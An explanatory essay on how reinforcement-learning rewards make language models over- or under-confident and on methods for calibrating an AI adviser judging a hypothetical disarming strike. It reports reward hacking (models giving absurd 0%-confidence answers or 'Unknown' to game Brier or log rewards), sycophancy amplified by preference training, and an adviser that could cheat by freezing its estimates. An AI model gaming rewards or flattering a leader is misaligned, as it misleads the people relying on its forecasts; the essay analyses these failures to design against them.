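A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This produces a base model, whose probabilities are often fairly well calibrated. Companies then make the model more useful through reinforcement learning, in which it receives a numerical reward for each answer and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well.

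*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Under this marking, admitting ignorance never scores better than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. The paper examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

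Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold in the question and penalise mistakes to match. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should decline, because it expects to lose a point by answering, while one that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point. By asking at several thresholds, developers can find out how sure a model is without asking it for a number.

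The remedy is less practical for the very high probabilities that a disarming strike needs. At a threshold of 99.9%, one mistake would cancel out 999 right answers, so a model's reward would depend mostly on rare errors.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, rewarding it only for whether its answers were right. Its calibration error on six other sets of questions rose from 40 to 46 points.

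Training on human preferences is another cause of overconfidence. Companies often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model scores the language model's answers during training. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the people who compare answers are biased against expressions of uncertainty, though they don't prefer extra-confident wording to plain statements. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models consistently rated the same response higher when it came with a high confidence score than with a low one, even if people had rejected that response.

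The problem has persisted in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top model on a standard ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Their accuracy at picking right answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. The researchers then found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models tended to score direct answers higher on questions they had judged correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they had judged incorrectly. The same technique didn't work well against a bias towards answers that agree with the user.

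Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly reward affects the probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a leader hints that a strike will work, and 40% of the model's answers agree before training. If answers that agree get one more point of reward than those that don't, their share rises to 64% when *β* is 1 and 83% when *β* is 2.

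The effect depends on how confident the model was before training. If only 1% of its answers had agreed, the same training with *β* at 2 would raise the share to just 7%. The pressure therefore has little effect on questions the model already answers reliably, and the most effect where evidence is scarce, as it is for an untestable operation.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that exaggeration no longer pays. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q* that the answer is right. Let *c* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

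*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so honest confidence earns the most reward on average. The expected reward is then *p*², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states 70% and 0.40 when it states 100%.

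The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reported 70% confidence would average −0.21, while one that gave a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect score of zero. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same weakness even with a point added for correctness. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19 if it answered honestly, so it would score higher by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

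Something like this may have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Before training, a small model solved 15% or 30% of a set of hard maths problems, depending on the answer format. After training with Brier or logarithmic rewards, it solved almost none of them, but its calibration error was only half a point. A model that gave up on every problem would produce these results, but so could other training failures.

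An adviser asked whether a strike will succeed can't escape this way, because its whole answer is a probability of yes. For such questions, developers can use a proper scoring rule without the extra term, but the choice of rule still matters near certainty. Suppose each target has a 99% chance of being destroyed and the adviser says 99.9%. Under the Brier score, this exaggeration adds about 0.00008 to the expected penalty, less than a hundredth of what saying 60% would add when the right figure is 50%. Training would hardly correct it, although the success of a disarming strike can depend on the difference. Under the logarithmic score, the exaggeration adds about two thirds as much as saying 60% instead of 50%, so that score suits very high probabilities better.

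Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 3 points on questions like those it had trained on, compared with 37 for a model trained only to give correct answers. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 62% and 63%.

### Training on the news

Training a model to forecast real events requires far more questions than people have written by hand. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model turned each article into up to three questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. A second model removed questions that were ambiguous or gave away the answer. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained.

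More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before the checks for giveaways, and a model trained without those checks became worse at forecasting. Developers who wrote training questions from military history would face the same risk, because historians often describe a battle's preparations in ways that hint at who won.

Chandak and colleagues also had to change the reward. With Damani and colleagues' formula, their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. On a hard question where the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, a guess stated with 10% confidence earns only 0.01 points on average, so the reward did little to encourage guessing. Chandak and colleagues added another point for a correct answer, which raises that average to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

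They tested the resulting model, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025. Its forecasts scored better on a version of the Brier score for open-ended questions than those of an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. Its calibration also improved on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning that didn't involve forecasting.

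The effect on consistency is less clear. The paper's main text reports a 44% improvement on one measure of whether long-term forecasts are consistent with each other, but the detailed results give 15%. In those results, the probabilities for an event and its opposite also contradicted each other more after training than before.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model that searches for evidence itself, using only about 2,100 questions. The model's calibration error fell from 18.5 to 12.8 points, and its forecasts scored slightly better than those of every larger model in the comparison. The advantage came mostly from questions that a prediction market had priced between 30% and 70%. This is encouraging for a leader's adviser, because those questions have no clear answer that a search could find.

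### Does the skill carry over to untestable cases?

Researchers have tested whether calibration training on one kind of question helps with another, and their results vary widely. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a model trained with the Brier score on trivia was no better calibrated on maths problems than before training. A second version, trained on targets based on entropy (a measure of how spread out a model's possible answers are), was very well calibrated on both. The table compares these calibration errors, in points, with those Damani and colleagues found.

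| Training | Questions like those in training | Different questions | Different questions, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, correctness and Brier score | 3 | 21 | 40 |
| *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Brier score | 16 | 33 | 32 |
| *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, entropy | 7 | 3 | 32 |

Damani and colleagues' training halved the error on different questions, but the remaining error of 21 points is still large. An adviser with that error might give a 90% chance of success to plans that work 69% of the time.

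Other experiments also had mixed results. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that Damani and colleagues' method matched the best available calibration on computer code but not on mathematics. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on true answers to trivia questions lost its advantage over other methods on biomedical questions. By contrast, in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a companion program trained to judge a model's confidence on maths stayed well calibrated on factual questions. *CALIBER* (2026) found better calibration on unfamiliar questions, but clear errors remained.

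These experiments all trained models on one set of questions with known answers and tested them on another. Applying that training to a strike whose outcome will never be known is a bigger step. Forecasting systems also train mostly on short-term events, and in one dataset that *AlphaBet* (2026) describes, the median question resolved after eight days. Many situations barely change in eight days, so a model can earn a good reward by expecting things to stay as they are. That habit helps little in judging an attack meant to change the situation overnight. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of news questions had not yet been tested in tournaments against expert forecasters.

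Rewarding an adviser for its answers to resolved questions doesn't determine what it will say about unresolved ones. Two advisers could give identical, perfectly calibrated answers to every question with an outcome, while one gives the strike a 90% chance and the other 50%. Both would earn the same reward, so training could not favour either.

A calibrated adviser may have a general ability to recognise thin evidence, as the earlier reply suggested, and the successful transfers make this more plausible. Developers can strengthen the case by including questions that are hard to judge for the same reasons as the strike, such as old intelligence, an opponent who reacts and few precedents. They still have to assume that the ability carries over from those questions to the strike itself.

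### Borrowing calibration from a trusted forecaster

Developers can sometimes correct an adviser without any outcomes, if its forecasts contradict those of a forecaster they trust more. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the forecaster to be improved the primary model and the trusted one the reference. Its example is an investment that may double in value, but the same numbers also work for a large set of planned strikes.

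Suppose the adviser gives half the plans a 10% chance of success and the other half a 70% chance. The reference can't tell good plans from bad ones and gives all of them 50%, but developers know that it is calibrated. The correction then takes three steps:

1. The adviser's forecasts imply an average success rate of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%.
2. If the reference is calibrated, the true average is 50%, so the adviser's forecasts can't all be right.
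3. The smallest correction, measured by squared changes, that brings the average to 50% adds 10 points to each forecast, giving 20% and 80%.

The corrected forecasts still distinguish the stronger plans from the weaker ones, and their average Brier score is better by exactly 0.01 no matter how the successes are divided between the two groups. For example, if the weaker plans never worked and the stronger ones always did, the score would fall from 0.05 to 0.04. In that case, the correction would worsen the forecasts for the weaker plans but improve those for the stronger plans by more.

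The guarantee depends on the 50% being right. If the true success rate were 40%, the same correction would make the average score worse by 0.01. The break-even point is 45%, so a fairly small error in the reference can make the correction harmful. The 50% considered earlier for surprise attacks on enemy air forces came from two successes in four cases, far too few to distinguish 50% from 45%, or even from 20%.

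Kong and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with three families of 8-billion-parameter models. The primary model in each family was the finished version, and the reference was its base model, which was less accurate but better calibrated. The correction reduced calibration error by more than 40% in every family, with almost no effect on accuracy. The table gives the errors, in points, on a test of general knowledge.

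| Model family | Reference | Finished model before correction | Finished model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 2.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 |
| Ministral 3 | 5.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 |

The correction can work with an imperfect reference. On a common-sense test, Ministral's base model had an error of 13.5 points, but the correction reduced the finished model's error from 16.9 to 5.7. Kong and colleagues prove that some improvement remains as long as the reference's error is small enough compared with the contradiction between the two forecasters.

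But because the questions had answers, Kong and colleagues knew that the base models made good references. They recommend that developers without such knowledge check the reference on a small set of questions with known answers. Developers can't build such a set for disarming strikes. They could check a base model on resolved military questions, but they would be assuming that its calibration carries over to strikes. Training an adviser on resolved questions requires the same assumption.

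The method also corrects only contradictions. If the adviser had given half the plans 30% and the other half 70%, the average would already have been 50%, so the method would have changed nothing, even if every plan really had a 50% chance. When a human staff and an adviser disagree about strikes, the method can't show which to use as the reference.

### Scoring answers against other answers

In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the other respondents will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the respondents predicted.

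Suppose the question is whether a strike will work, and 60% of a large group say yes and 40% say no. If the group had predicted 75% yes and 25% no, the scores are:

- Yes: ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −0.22
- No: ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47

Although most people said yes, "no" earns more because it was more common than respondents predicted. Respondents also receive a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

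People can expect honest answers to score well because they reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately doubts the strike will expect doubt to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so will expect "no" to score well. The argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and reason about one another as Bayesians. It also assumes that the others answer honestly.

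*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this score to train a language model to resist pressure from users. After a user had stated a view, the model answered the same true-or-false question many times, and each answer was treated as coming from a separate respondent. Each answer included a prediction of how often the others would say "true", and Prelec's formula determined its reward without using the correct answer. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time instead of 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training without the prediction score brought no improvement.

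This training could be very useful for an adviser, since a leader who wants a strike may press for a favourable answer. Accuracy rose because the model had been giving way under pressure when its belief was usually right. When its belief is wrong, the same training would make it stick to the mistake more firmly. Mytsyk and colleagues state that the method draws out the model's belief, which may differ from the truth.

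Rewarding simple agreement is riskier. Some developers train models by treating the most common of many answers as correct. Suppose an adviser relies on an outdated report that the enemy's launchers are in their shelters, and therefore predicts in 95 of 100 answers that the strike will work. Training on the majority answer would push that share towards 100, although all 95 answers depend on one report, and the leader would lose the few dissenting answers that might have served as a warning.

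Prelec's score favors a minority answer only when that answer is more common than predicted. If predicted agreement had been 97%, the 5% of answers that were "no" would each have scored 0.51. If it had been 90%, "no" would have scored −0.69 and "yes" 0.05, so the score would also have rewarded the shared mistake. These scores would be the same wherever the launchers were, because the formula uses only answers and predictions of answers.

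Answers from respondents with separate sources would be less likely to share a mistake than a hundred answers from one model, or from several models that read the same report.

### Simulated outcomes calibrate the adviser to the simulator

Simulation seems to solve the shortage of outcomes. Developers could run a million imaginary strikes, ask the adviser for a probability before each one, and reward it with a proper scoring rule. The adviser might become perfectly calibrated on these strikes and still be badly wrong about real ones, for the following reasons:

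1. In each training case, the simulator decides whether the strike succeeds.
2. The adviser's expected reward is highest when its stated probability equals the probability that the simulator will produce a success, given what the adviser has seen.
3. The real probability of success does not appear anywhere in the reward.
4. So training moves the adviser towards the simulator's probability, and towards the real one only where the two agree.

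The second step follows from the definition of a proper scoring rule, which applies whatever produces the outcomes. Suppose the strike succeeds in 95% of runs of the earlier simulator, which left out launcher movements, but would succeed 83% of the time in reality. An adviser that says 95% receives the highest average reward. One that notices the omission and says 83% scores 0.0144 worse per case on average under the Brier score. Over many cases, training would teach it to stop making the correction.

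Training on more simulated strikes would make this worse, because the adviser would learn the simulator's patterns more exactly. The adviser's test results would also look excellent, because its 95% forecasts would come true in 95% of new simulations.

Developers could respond by using several simulators: one in which the launchers stay put, one in which some of them move, and one in which the enemy often learns of the attack in advance. Suppose a plan succeeds in 95% of runs in the first simulator, 83% in the second and 60% in the third. If developers use the three equally often and the adviser can't tell which one is running, its best answer is the average, about 79%, which is more cautious than 95%.

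The adviser can also learn which clues matter. Suppose reports of a leak appear in 10% of the runs of the first two simulators and 40% of the runs of the third. After reading such a report, the adviser should think the run is twice as likely to come from the third simulator as from the other two combined, and its best answer falls to about 70%. It would learn to treat signs of a leak as a reason for doubt, which would also be sensible in a real crisis.

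Varying simulators has worked well in robotics. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulations with many different settings for friction, size and weight, and the real hand could then turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. But when the real hand dropped the cube, the engineers could add whatever they had missed to the simulator, whereas a planner can't test a disarming strike and correct the simulator afterward.

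How often developers use each simulator in training also affects the answer. If they ran the most favourable one 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the adviser's best answer would rise from 79% to about 90%, and a leader who needs a probability above 80% would go ahead. The developers' opinion about which simulator to trust would have decided the result, even though the figure would seem to be calculated from millions of cases. A person makes the same guess when correcting a single simulation for model error, but training builds the guess into the model, where the leader can't see or question it.

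An average also cannot fall outside the range of its parts. If all three simulators overestimate how well the attacker can find launchers, and the real chance of success is 40%, no weighted average of 60%, 83% and 95% will be that low. Developers can hold back one simulator and check whether an adviser trained on the others is still calibrated on it. A failure would show that the adviser relies too heavily on the simulators it was trained on, but a pass would be little evidence against an error that all the simulators share.

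Simulated strikes are still good for teaching an adviser the parts of the problem that don't depend on the enemy, such as how small risks add up across many targets or how a shared fault makes failures cluster. These lessons are mathematical, so an adviser can learn them correctly from a simulator even if the simulator's model of the enemy is wrong. Developers could limit simulated training to these lessons, and have the adviser report a simulator's prediction and the adviser's own correction as separate numbers.

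### What each method has to assume

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes about the strike | What happens if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper scores on resolved questions | Many past questions with answers | Calibration carries over to questions that never resolve | The adviser has a good record and a wrong estimate |
| Correction by a trusted reference | A batch of forecasts from both forecasters | The reference is nearly calibrated on strikes | The correction can make good forecasts worse |
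| Bayesian truth serum | Many answers, with predictions of the other answers | The respondents' honest beliefs are accurate | The adviser states a shared mistake more firmly |
| Simulated outcomes | One or more simulators | The simulators, in the proportions used, resemble the world | The adviser repeats the simulators' errors with confidence |

The first assumption is the easiest to investigate, because developers can train an adviser on some subjects and test it on others that are increasingly unlike them. If an adviser trained on sport stays calibrated on elections, and one trained on elections stays calibrated on wars, calibration is more likely to hold for strikes. Developers can also test parts of a reference such as a simulator against missile flights and satellite images, but they can't test its predictions of how an enemy's leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. Prelec's score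 gives them the least information about the world, so it is best used to remove flattery and should not count as evidence that an estimate is right.

A developer can combine these methods, but that doesn't combine their guarantees. For example, a developer might use an adviser trained on resolved questions as the trusted reference for one trained on simulations. If the two contradicted each other, the correction would move the second towards the first. The result would then depend on whether the first adviser's calibration carries over to strikes, as it would if the developer used that adviser alone.

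None of these rewards teaches an adviser to state its confidence in an estimate separately from the likelihood. A 70% forecast based on a thousand missile tests receives the same reward as a 70% forecast based on a rumour, if the outcome is the same. Developers could train advisers to state confidence separately with Friedman and Zeckhauser's idea of saying how far an estimate might move. The adviser might give a strike a 70% chance of success and add a one in five chance that its estimate will be above 80% after another month of surveillance. A month later, developers could score the second claim even if nobody had carried out the strike.

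An adviser could cheat by predicting that its estimate will not change and then keeping it the same whatever the new evidence shows. To prevent this, developers could have a separate copy of the model, which has not seen the prediction, make the later estimate from the new evidence. The adviser would then learn how much the estimates of a model like itself change. This is useful to a leader deciding whether to wait, but both copies could still move towards the same wrong number.
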